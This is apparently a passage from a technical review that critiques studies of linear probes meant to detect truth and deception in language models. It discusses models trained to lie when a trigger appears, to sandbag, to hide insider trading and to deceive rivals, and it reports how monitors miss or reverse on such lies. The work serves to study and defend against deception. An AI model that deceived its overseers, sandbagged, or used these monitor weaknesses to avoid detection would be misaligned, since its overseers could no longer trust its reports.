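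Bao and colleagues conclude that simple probes cannot construct a truth direction on their own. That is correct for new statements, but by Cover's count, probes on the random network could probably still have fitted the training statements perfectly. The experiment covers only one topic at one layer, but the gap is too large to plausibly be chance.

Random networks don't always give such low scores. In the earlier GPT-2 experiment, a linear probe on random weights still did far better than always choosing the most common part of speech. A probe can still recognise some words from a random network's activations, and many words have a usual part of speech. The truth of a statement about an animal depends on how two words fit together, so recognising each word separately isn't enough. An honesty or deception dataset could easily be more like the part-of-speech task. If the prompt contains "be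 honest" or "be deceptive", a random network will probably carry enough information about those words to later tokens for a probe to predict the label.

A low score with random weights shows that the probe depends on something the model learned, but doesn't identify what. Training also teaches a model which words are likely to follow one another and which statements people often make, and randomising the weights destroys this knowledge along with any representation of truth. A probe that measured text probability would therefore also fall to chance.

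For a model trained to deceive, the natural comparison is the same model before that training. Al Zami and colleagues applied this control to a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to deny knowing a user's gender. The knowledge direction scored 0.861 on activations from the trained version, and a similar direction scored 0.629 on the original model's activations for the same transcripts. The difference suggests that the probe detects something the extra training introduced, not just something in the text. However, the random band extended to 0.824, the honest and deceptive transcripts differ in topic, and the corresponding test on Mistral scored only 0.440. For models trained to lie when a trigger appears, either the original model already separated the two classes or the knowledge direction stayed inside the random band.

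Comparing stages of ordinary training can also show where a feature comes from. Heidari and colleagues found that evaluation and ordinary prompts were already separable in two Olmo models with public checkpoints before any training to act as an assistant. The first stage of that training improved the separation, and later stages barely changed the direction.

### Classifiers that see only the text

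A common text-only baseline is TF-IDF with logistic regression. It represents each text by how often each word occurs, gives less weight to words that appear in many texts, and fits a linear classifier to the results. These features don't encode what words mean, and they capture word order only within any short phrases the researcher includes.

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) used this baseline for probes that detect whether an assistant gives in to a user. In each conversation, the user makes a false claim or states an opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user objects with a phrase such as "That's plain wrong." The label is whether the assistant abandons its position in its next reply. They balanced conversation length and cut the text of the reply after the point where the assistant's position was clear.

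| Model | Type of claim | Activation probe | Words of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.92 | 0.84 |

*AUROC from Baez and colleagues.*

Baez and colleagues suggest that the activations contain some structure that the text does not. The two gaps on Gemma are too small to be strong evidence for this, since each trial had only about 100 test conversations. The gap of 0.08 on Llama is stronger evidence, but the weakness of the text classifier may explain it. A classifier that counts words may not learn from 800 training conversations that "I stand corrected" and "you're right" mean the same thing, whereas the model that produced the activations has already learned this. Alain and Bengio's argument implies that a capable enough text classifier could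 close any such gap.

A high text-only score doesn't prove that the probe relies on the same words either. Giving in to a user is visible in the reply, and another language model assigned the labels by reading the conversation, so the words should predict them. But high AUROC on these conversations is still weak evidence of a hidden state. One of the study's main conclusions is that Llama represents the two kinds of sycophancy differently, because a probe trained on factual claims scored only 0.61 on opinions and one trained on opinions scored 0.70 on factual claims. Scores would drop in the same way if each probe had learned the typical phrases of its own dataset. Training the word-frequency classifier on each dataset and testing it on the other would help to separate these explanations.

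### Words that do not transfer

Merrill and Srivastava (2026) found the opposite for deception in reasoning. In *The Point of No Return*, they placed four models in five situations where deceiving someone could help the model, including a card game, a used-car sale and a job negotiation. At selected sentences of a model's reasoning, they kept the text up to that point, sampled 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception. A sentence that raised the deception rate by more than 30 percentage points counted as a commitment to deceive. They then trained classifiers to recognise such sentences in four of the situations and tested them in the fifth.

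Word-frequency classifiers scored between 0.470 and 0.544, close to chance, while classifiers trained on the last token's activations scored between 0.645 and 0.714. Both kinds of classifier were ensembles of decision trees rather than linear probes.

These figures come from tests in a new situation, so they are not comparable with the 0.84 to 0.97 for sycophancy, which Baez and colleagues measured on new conversations of the same kind. The vocabulary of selling a car is little help in recognising a bluff at cards, but word frequencies could still predict deception very well within each situation. The near-chance scores make it unlikely that shared vocabulary explains the activation results in a new situation. They don't rule out that the probes detect some other feature that is expressed in different words each time, such as how confidently the model is reasoning.

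### A margin over the best text baseline

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) scores every probe by its margin over the strongest of several baselines that use only the question. These baselines draw on word frequencies, simple features such as length and the year mentioned, the subject area, and the expected difficulty. The text-only score therefore affects the headline figure, which it would not do if it were only reported in an appendix.

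The probes read the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. One predicted whether a model that failed to answer correctly would refuse or give a wrong answer. It beat the best baseline's accuracy by 16.3 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B and 7.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. For Llama 3.2 3B the margin was 2.2 points, which is within the variation between test folds. Another probe, closer to a truth probe, predicted whether the answer would be correct. On Qwen it beat the best baseline by 3 points or less, also within the variation between folds.

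Kazei notes that small margins slightly overstate the probe's advantage, because the probe's score is the best of 29 layers, while the baseline's is the best of only four classifiers. A fair baseline should be given all the text before the token that the probe reads, and none after it. For a deception probe that averages over the reply, this means the prompt, any instructions and the reply. A baseline given only the reply could miss an instruction to lie that the probe detects easily.

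### When the label is also the source

Some datasets cannot show whether a probe detects anything beyond differences in the text. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish three types of reasoning: deductive, inductive and abductive (finding the best explanation). Each type came from a different benchmark, with 250 questions per benchmark. The probes reached 100% accuracy under cross-validation. But the benchmarks differ in subject and vocabulary, and the abductive questions offer two answers instead of four. A probe could therefore score 100% by distinguishing the benchmarks, without detecting the type of reasoning.

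To remove the effect of format, Sahoo and colleagues predicted the activations from the source benchmark, number of options and response length, then subtracted the prediction. Probes trained on what remained scored about 33.5%, essentially chance. They conclude that the original separation comes entirely from format.

That conclusion is too strong. In this dataset the source and the reasoning type are the same label, so subtracting the prediction from source removes the difference between the class means. As in Roger's experiment, $w^{\top}\Delta$ is then zero in every direction, so a linear probe's accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent the three types of reasoning.

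Their other controls don't settle the matter. They report 33.3% accuracy for a classifier that sees only the number of options, but a rule that labels every two-option question abductive and guesses on the rest would get 66.7%. When they kept only four-option questions, the probe still separated the two remaining benchmarks almost perfectly, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. They also steered the model along the differences between class means and compared the effect with 20 random directions. The reported p-value of 0.286 means that five of the 20 did at least as well. With 20 random directions, the lowest possible p-value was 0.048.

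The study shows that 100% accuracy on such data is not evidence that the model represents reasoning type. A deception probe has the same problem if its deceptive replies come from one benchmark and its honest ones from ordinary chats. Regressing out the source would also remove the signal that separates deceptive replies from honest ones, so the researcher needs both kinds of reply from each source.

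## Truth probes tested on new topics and sentence forms

A truth probe may be detecting another feature that correlates with truth in its training data. Testing the probe on unseen statements of the same kind cannot reveal this, because the feature correlates with truth in those statements too. A stronger test uses statements that are true or false in the same sense, but in which the suspected feature no longer correlates with truth.

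| Change to the data | Example | What it separates from truth |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Train on cities, test on chemical elements | Vocabulary and memorised items |
| Negation | "The city of Paris is not in Australia" | Whether the two names belong together |
| Logical form | Two facts joined by "and" | The truth of either fact alone |
| Task | Train on statements, test on exam answers | The format of the text |
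| Prompt | Ask "Is the following correct?" first | Reading a statement without being asked to judge it |

An AUROC far below 0.5, as with the denials of dangerous knowledge, suggests that the probe detects a real feature that has reversed, rather than nothing relevant. Training a second probe on the new data also helps explain a failure. If the second probe does well, the information is there and the first probe missed it. If both do badly, the model may not know the answer.

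### Negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers passed a test on new topics. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann repeated that experiment and also tested the classifiers on negated sentences, where accuracy fell by roughly 20%, according to a review of earlier transfer tests in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025).

In the same year, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements together with their negations, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by tracking text probability instead of truth. Negation reverses the correlation between truth and probability, so the correlation is only about 0.1 in an equal mixture of their city statements and the negations, provided that probability varies equally in both halves. Azizian and colleagues note that including negations helped, but that the probes still did worse on unfamiliar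 datasets.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, traced the failure to a second direction. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In simplified form, the activation is

$$h=\mu_p+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P+\text{noise}.$$

The general direction $t_G$ separates true from false in both kinds of sentence. The polarity direction $t_P$ separates them too, but the opposite way round in negated sentences. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements points along $t_G+t_P$, while true and false negated statements differ along $t_G-t_P$. Projecting one onto the other gives

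$$(t_G+t_P)^{\top}(t_G-t_P)=\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2,$$

so the probe ranks negated statements backwards whenever $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves only $t_G$.

The relative lengths of $t_G$ and $t_P$ depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 $t_G$ explained more. Their logistic regression probes behaved much as the formula predicts. A probe trained on affirmative city statements was almost perfect on new affirmative ones from layer 4 onward, but its AUROC on negated statements was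 close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers, it began to classify both affirmative and negated statements correctly.

Poulis and colleagues say that the early probes mostly capture sentence polarity, but a probe that detected only the word "not" would score 0.5 on a test set in which every statement contains it. A score near 0 suggests a correlated-concept confound, in which the probe detects whether the city belongs to the country rather than whether the statement is true. The early layers contain this information but have not yet combined it with the "not", as in the earlier example of true and false statements at opposite corners of a square.

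Bao and colleagues attribute poor generalization to the language model rather than the probe. For each of six topics, they trained probes at one layer per model on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

| Model | Layer | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 12 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 13 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 4 of 6 |
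| Llama-3.1-70B | 33 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 33 | 6 of 6 |

*Transfer from affirmative to negated statements, from Bao and colleagues.*

They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. The trend is clear, but the threshold counts an AUROC of 0.49 and one of 0.05 equally as failures. On Llama-2-7B, all six topics scored below 0.5. That would happen only about once in 64 times if the probes had detected nothing relevant, so on some topics they probably did separate true from false statements, but in the wrong direction.

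The choice of layer may also explain some of the failures. The Llama-3.1-8B probes used layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong in the instruction-tuned version of the model. The formula then predicts scores near chance, above 0.5 on some topics and below it on others. Poulis and colleagues found strong transfer between affirmative and negated city statements in later layers of all four of their models, including Gemma-2-2b, so a small model can pass this test, at least on one topic. Probing Llama-2-7B at every layer would show whether it combines the fact with "not" in later layers or not at all.

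### Searching for truth without labels

Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search to avoid human labels and anything that correlates with them. Its objective rewards only consistent and confident answers to the "yes" and "no" versions of each question. They hoped that few features other than truth would meet this condition.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes–no feature of a question can satisfy the condition. Take any rule $g(q)$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe output $p^{+}=g(q)$ for the "yes" version and $p^{-}=1-g(q)$ for the "no" version. The training objective becomes

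$$\big[g-(1-(1-g))\big]^2+\min(g,1-g)^2=0,$$

since the first bracket is $g-g$ and one of $g$ and $1-g$ is always 0. No probe can do better, and this one's answer to each question is just $g(q)$.

The second theorem covers probes that are not perfectly confident. Any trained probe can be made to answer every question according to $g$, at no extra loss, by replacing both probabilities with 1 minus their values on each question where its answer differs from $g(q)$. The sum of the two probabilities stays equally far from 1, so the consistency term doesn't change. The confidence term doesn't change either, once the original objective is slightly corrected to treat values near 0 and near 1 alike.

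The theorems don't show that a linear probe can express every such rule, or that training would find it. Cover's count fills part of that gap. It implies that in 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe could satisfy the objective with practically any assignment of answers to up to 2,048 questions, counting both versions of each. On a dataset that small, only the training procedure and the prominence of each feature determine which assignment the probe finds.

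Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The method had recovered whether a review was positive without the extra word, but adding it reduced accuracy on the reviews to 50% in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Many of the 50 training runs separated Banana from Shed perfectly. Two simpler methods that don't use labels, clustering and principal components, also separated the prompts by the inserted word.

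A more realistic distractor was a sentence in the prompt giving the randomly chosen opinion of a character called Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as always answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but did not include her answer to the question. Almost half of the contrast-consistent search runs produced probes that predicted her wrong answer on companies but still classified other subjects well. The simpler methods were mostly accurate on companies too.

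These results don't establish that the probes detect Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when her opinion is explicit, the probe may only detect whether two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" match. Either way, it is not detecting the model's own knowledge. Logistic regression trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, but the distractors were random, so they couldn't help predict the labels. If Alice had been right 95% of the time, a probe trained with labels could also have learned her opinion.

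### From one dataset to dozens

By 2024 it was clear that probes trained on a single dataset often failed on others. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen et al., 2024) measured how much accuracy dropped for probes trained on TruthfulQA. A logistic regression probe on Llama-2-7B-chat reached 82.3% accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA answers but averaged 54.4% on eight other datasets. A difference-of-means probe fell from 77.1% to 50.7%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63.3% on the other datasets.

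They then trained on 41 datasets and tested on the same eight, which belong to three kinds of task absent from training: short questions, summaries and sentence completion.

| Method | Accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Text probability | 60.9% |
| Asking the model | 64.8% |
| Logistic regression | 69.2% |
| Difference of means | 70.5% |
| Retraining the whole model as a classifier | 77.7% |

*Average over eight datasets for Llama-2-7B-chat, from Liu and colleagues.*

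Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. One would expect this if the main problem is that probes learn features specific to a dataset. Liu and colleagues take the result as support for a universal truth direction.

Part of the result may have a less favourable explanation. GPT models wrote the false answers for many of the datasets, including TriviaQA. If their wording differs from that of the human reference answers, a probe could use the difference to predict the label in many datasets, and adding more datasets of this kind would strengthen the shortcut. A text-only classifier trained on the same 41 datasets would have been a useful comparison.

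Azizian and colleagues also trained on mixtures but reached the opposite conclusion. They used four datasets of general questions, one of biology questions and two of mathematical word problems. The model answered each question, another model judged the answer, and a linear probe predicted from the final token whether it was correct. Probes transferred well between similar factual datasets, such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but mostly failed to transfer between biology, mathematics and general questions. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh still gave much lower scores than training on the seventh itself. The same was true of a more flexible probe that routed each answer to one of 16 small neural networks.

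They explain this by the angles between probes. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with a higher similarity transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. But calling the probes "orthogonal" overstates how different their directions are. In the 3,584 dimensions of their main model, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.017, so a value of 0.3 would be 18 standard deviations above the average for random directions. A correlation of 0.59 leaves about two-thirds of the variation in transfer unexplained. Roger's sequence of orthogonal probes also showed that many directions at right angles can classify the same examples well, so the transfer scores are better evidence than the angles that the probes differ.

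Azizian and colleagues tried to keep the share of wrong answers that a probe accepts below 30% on a new task. With an ordinary probe, this share averaged 34% and exceeded 69% in a fifth of cases. The most cautious method of setting the threshold lowered the average to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

### Conjunctions, exam questions and counting

Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or", so the facts stayed the same but the model had to combine them. In Llama-3.1-8B, all the probes scored above 0.5 on every topic, and they did better on "and" than on "or" for three topics.

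This is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose false conjunctions are equally likely to have only the first part true, only the second part true, or neither. A probe that tracked only whether the second part was true would score 0.83. A probe that counted the true parts would score 1.0 on "and" sentences and 1.0 on "or" sentences without distinguishing between the two words. Mixing both kinds of sentence in one test set would lower the counting probe's score, because a sentence with one true part is false with "and" and true with "or".

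The same probes also worked on answers to exam questions (from the benchmark MMLU) and trivia questions. Putting solved examples before the question generally helped, and errors in some of those examples made almost no difference, though they would have misled a probe that detected any falsehood in the prompt. Probes trained on single statements beat probes trained on the exam questions, but the latter may have overfitted, because the exam set had only about 3,990 training answers for 4,096 dimensions.

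The statement probe was modestly useful as a filter. About 55.3% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the trivia questions were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. It therefore let through about 93% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones.

Poulis and colleagues looked for where transfer breaks down. Besides the city statements, they used equations with one, two or three operations and statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France" followed by a list. The model can check each city in a list of two without counting, and a probe trained on such lists was almost perfect on new ones. The same probe scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. When they trained a new probe for each list length, most of the drop in score came at three cities.

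Results on arithmetic were similar. A probe trained on equations with one operation did worse on equations with two and worse still on those with three, and a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. These low scores are hard to interpret because Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could do the arithmetic. Each arithmetic task also had only 700 training equations, which may be too few to find a faint direction in 4,096 dimensions.

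Transfer in the other direction gives the best evidence in this literature for a shared truth direction. At layer 25, a probe trained only on single-operation equations averaged 0.96 on simple, negated and conjoined city statements. The probe can't have relied on shared vocabulary, because equations and city names have none. It also can't have relied on whether two things belong together, because that would have reversed the ranking of the negated statements and kept the average at or below 0.67.

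The prompt also affects transfer. Probes trained on city statements with "Is the following correct?" before them and "Answer:" after them were nearly orthogonal, in many layers, to probes trained on the statements alone. With this and two similar instructions, the average for probes trained on single operations rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and probes trained on two operations, which had transferred weakly without instructions, averaged 0.96. Keeping the question but removing "Answer:" produced almost the same directions as using no instruction. Keeping "Answer:" but replacing the question with an irrelevant sentence did not improve transfer. The benefit apparently requires both the question and the cue to answer it.

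### Statements that are neither true nor false

A binary probe has to place every statement somewhere between true and false, including ones the model knows nothing about. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested this on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," along with true and false statements, affirmative and negated, about cities, medicines and word meanings.

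A calibration step let the binary probes, including those of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues, abstain by labelling a statement "neither" unless exactly one of the two labels fitted it. The probes still often classified invented statements confidently as true or false, and they did worse on topics absent from training. A probe trained on all three classes, which could also read every token of the statement, did better on both invented statements and new topics.

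The comparison favours the three-class probe because it was trained on invented names and the others were not. It may also have learned to recognise strange names, since "Staakess" differs from a real city in its spelling as well as in the information the model has about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that they need more natural examples. An unsettled claim about a familiar city would be a better test. The binary probes still failed, and the same failure would affect any monitor used on text with names that were not in the model's training data.

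They also conclude that models do not encode true and false as opposites, because the direction that separates true statements from all others is not the reverse of the one that separates false statements from all others. The method can produce this result even when true and false are opposites on a single axis. For example, if true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and unknown ones at (0, √3), all three groups are equally far apart. Subtracting the average of the other two groups gives the direction (1.5, −0.87) for true and (−1.5, −0.87) for false. The cosine between these directions is −0.5, whereas exactly opposite directions would have a cosine of −1.

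Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also report an "effective rank" of 1.93 for the two directions of their best probe, where 1 means a single axis and 2 means fully independent directions. By the usual definition, two directions of equal length with a cosine of −0.5 have an effective rank of 1.93, so this figure is compatible with a single axis for truth plus a separate one for unfamiliarity. Comparing true statements directly with false ones, and then unknown statements with both, would distinguish the two accounts.

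### Model, layer or data

Part of the dispute over a universal truth direction is about what counts as success. Bao and colleagues compare transferred probes with chance, Liu and colleagues compare them with chance and with the model's own answers, and Azizian and colleagues compare them with a probe trained on the target task. Liu and colleagues' probes also fall short when compared with probes trained on the target task. Their logistic regression probes averaged 69.2% on new tasks, against 79.1% when the training data included examples from the test datasets. All three sets of results are consistent with probes that partly transfer.

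Probes seem to score higher on better models, though parameter count is a poor measure of model quality. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the difference-of-means probe reached 77.1% on Mistral-7B, 73.9% on Llama-2-13B-chat and 70.5% on Llama-2-7B-chat. On Llama-2-13B-chat, the probe was only 1.2 points better than asking the model, so a higher probe score does not always mean a larger advantage over asking.

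The choice of layer can determine whether a probe passes the negation test, but it does not explain the sharpest disagreement between studies. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on equations works on facts, while Azizian and colleagues found that probes trained on mathematics do not. Both teams studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Poulis and colleagues probed layer 25 of 32. Azizian and colleagues got similar results at the last layer and at three-quarters of the model's depth, which is close to layer 25. The disagreement must therefore come mainly from the data and from what the labels mean.

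One label marks whether a short given statement is true, and the other marks whether the model's own answer is correct, often after several steps of working. A probe can predict the second label by detecting that a question is easy or that the model is confident, and the signs of difficulty may differ between a word problem and a biology question. The modest success of the statement probes on Llama's own trivia answers suggests that the two labels overlap only partly. A direct test would train one probe on the model's own answers and another on correct and incorrect answers supplied to it, using the same questions and layer for both. If each probe worked on the other's data, the failures that Azizian and colleagues found would more likely be due to the type of task than to the difference in labels.

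## Deception probes tested where lying no longer coincides with instructions or style

The easiest way to collect examples of deception is to tell a model to deceive. Every deceptive example then comes with an instruction to lie, so a probe trained on this data may detect the instruction instead of the lie. To separate the two, researchers need cases where a model lies without being told to, or where the true answer goes against its instructions.

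### From paired instructions to insider trading

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo (2025) trained their main probe on the instruction pairs described earlier. In each pair, the same true fact follows an honest and a dishonest instruction, so the training data contain instructions to deceive but no deception. They left out the last five tokens of each fact, because up to that point the sentence could still end in a truth or a lie. The probe is a regularised logistic regression at layer 22 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and a reply's score is the average of the probe's scores on its tokens.

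In the tests, Llama wrote its own replies. GPT-4o graded most of them as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and the main results exclude the ambiguous ones.

| Test | What the model does | Honest / deceptive replies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Answers in character when a lie would help | 84 / 203 | 0.964 |
| Insider trading, report | Reports an illegal trade to its manager | 669 / 336 | 0.999 |
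| Insider trading, follow-up | Answers when the manager asks about the tip | 24 / 630 | 0.974 |
| Sandbagging | Fails questions about dangerous science on purpose | 511 / 420 | 0.983 |

*Deceptive against honest replies in the same test, from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.*

A monitor also has to avoid flagging ordinary conversations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore set the threshold so that the probe flagged only 1% of Llama's replies to everyday requests. At that threshold, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the published code for setting the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive replies. If one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, a monitor with that detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would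 raise about 14 false alarms for every lie it caught.

The probe also gave high scores to honest replies in the test scenarios, often above the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think the probe partly detects whether a scenario has anything to do with deception. This would help it catch lies at a fixed threshold, because everyday requests rarely involve deception. But it would not explain the AUROC of 0.999 on insider-trading reports, since the honest and deceptive reports come from the same scenario.

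Other features probably contribute. In one role-play, an employee honestly admitted exaggerating their part in a project, and the reply scored at the very top of the range for ordinary replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the probe tracks something close to morality. The sandbagging test has two further cues. Its system prompt tells the model to fail questions about dangerous science and answer others properly, so a question's subject largely determines the label. The prompt also contains an instruction to give false answers, as the training data does. They also trained a probe on role-play replies, which did much worse on this test, and they suggest one reason is that its training data lacked such an instruction.

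The threshold is also sensitive to the choice of layer. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues read the activations two layers later, the share of lies caught fell to almost zero on both insider-trading tests, although the probe still separated deceptive from honest replies fairly well. GPT-4o did about as well as the probe when it read the whole transcript, because most of the lies were blatant and the tested model often disclosed them in its written reasoning. The researchers conclude that such probes are promising but not yet a robust defence.

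### Liars' Bench and the question of belief

Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench from several kinds of lie, some told by models prompted to lie and some by models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that the Apollo probes had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of the benchmark's settings. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest replies it doesn't flag.

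A probe can rank replies well and still have a balanced accuracy near 50%. If a new setting raises the scores of all replies above the threshold, the probe flags everything and gets 50%, even if every lie still scores above every honest reply. This could plausibly have happened with the Apollo probe, since it gave honest replies high scores, and AUROC would show whether it did.

Moustafa and colleagues report AUROCs for four of the settings, although they trained their logistic regression probe on somewhat different data from the Apollo probe. At the benchmark's layer depth, their probe scored 0.76 on Mistral when the model pretended to be human, 0.64 when it gave wrong answers to hazardous questions, 0.40 when it denied knowing the user's gender, and 0.14 when it denied dangerous knowledge. In the last two settings, the probe ranked honest responses above deceptive ones more often than not,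 so a better threshold would not have helped.

The problem could also lie in the labels. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to deny something may have learned the denial as a reflex, or may have come to believe it. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and in most of them found little evidence that the models believed their statements were false. They also found errors in the labels for the hazardous questions in Liars' Bench. These errors are consistent with another result from Moustafa and colleagues. At the same depth, probes trained within each setting reached 0.94 to 1.00 on three settings, but only 0.75 on the wrong answers to hazardous questions.

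To get more reliable labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to mention a hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their replies. One model reasoned that a user was female and used feminine endings when translating her sentence into French, but replied "I don't know" when she asked about her gender directly. When the original models were prompted to lie, three detectors that used activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained models, the medians fell to 0.52 and 0.50 for the two existing detectors, and to 0.65 for the third, a new probe that reads the activations after the question "Did you lie?"

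Wrong labels therefore probably do not fully explain the results on Liars' Bench. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues point out that they had selected models whose beliefs were visible in that reasoning.

### A secret bit for allies and rivals

Training labels alone can make a truth or deception probe score far below 0.5 on a deceptive model, so such a score does not by itself show that the model has learned to hide the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival.

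| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In conversations with allies, the secret bit and the prescribed answer have identical labels, so training a probe for either one on these conversations produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Testing on more conversations with allies cannot show which of the two properties the probe detects.

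With rivals, the two properties are always opposite. Let $s_1$ be the probe's score on a random rival trial whose bit is 1, and $s_0$ its score on one whose bit is 0. As a probe for the bit, it has an AUROC of $P(s_1>s_0)$. As a probe for the prescribed answer, it has

$$P(s_0>s_1)=1-P(s_1>s_0),$$

with ties counted as one half on each side. The two AUROCs must therefore add up to one. A truth probe that scores 0.01 on rivals is also a prescribed-answer probe that scores 0.99. The identity does not determine which score will be high, but it shows that a low truth score need not mean that the truth has disappeared from the activations. The situation resembles that of negated statements, where a probe trained only on affirmative ones can reverse its ranking.

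Jayabahu then trained Google's Gemma-2-9B to play the game for rewards. Each prompt assigned two random letters to 0 and 1, so no letter had a fixed meaning. The trained model gave every rival the false answer. Over three training runs, a final-layer probe fitted only on ally conversations averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on new rival conversations. A probe fitted on both ally and rival conversations scored 1.000 on the same activations.

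The probe fitted on both had about 700 training examples against 350, and it needed correct labels for the rival conversations. Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers of examples, and so does not claim that separating the labels explains the whole gain. A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the reversal, because it would normally move a score towards 0.5, not to 0.006. The need for labels is a more serious limit in practice, because nobody has labelled lies from a model whose deception is undiscovered.

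The prompt also states the bit, so the probe might be reading a stored copy of it. In another version of the game, an instructed Gemma model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas a probe could read a stated bit by layer 4. This suggests that the probe can also detect an inferred answer. But attempts to train a model to deceive rivals about an inferred bit failed, so Jayabahu could not repeat the main result with an inferred bit.

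Probes fitted on ally conversations do not always reverse on rival ones. Two other models learned to give all rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and the probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on these models. With Llama-3.1-8B, the wording of the system prompt changed the outcome. Jayabahu fitted one probe on a reference prompt and another on a variant of it, and both classified held-out ally conversations under the variant with 100% accuracy. On rival conversations under the variant, one probe scored 0.986 and the other 0.080.

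The same argument applies to instruction pairs. If a model lies at rate $d_H$ under honest instructions and $d_D$ under dishonest ones, then the label "the instruction was dishonest" agrees with "the model lied" in a share

$$\tfrac12\big[(1-d_H)+d_D\big]$$

of examples. With rates of 2% and 90%, the two labels agree 94% of the time, and a probe for either will look like a good probe for the other. In the Apollo pairs, both rates are zero because all the supplied replies are true, so the label records only the instruction. In a related control, Jayabahu inserted replies that never mentioned the value of the bit and therefore could not be lies. Probes could still tell which instruction the model had received.

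### Role-play and three reversed correlations

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes, all linear, on falsehoods that models produce in character. They set up 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models answered each question twice, as the ordinary assistant and as the persona. Asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, for instance, the assistant says no and the conspiracy theorist says yes. After filtering and a manual check, 8,916 replies remained.

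In these data the system prompt reveals the label, because every false reply follows a persona prompt and every true reply an assistant prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore made a second version in which both replies follow the persona prompt. They also built three datasets in which truth goes against a feature that often accompanies it:

- Likelihood: the prompt contains wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, so the model finds the next false answer more likely than the true one.
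- Persona belief: the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not say so.
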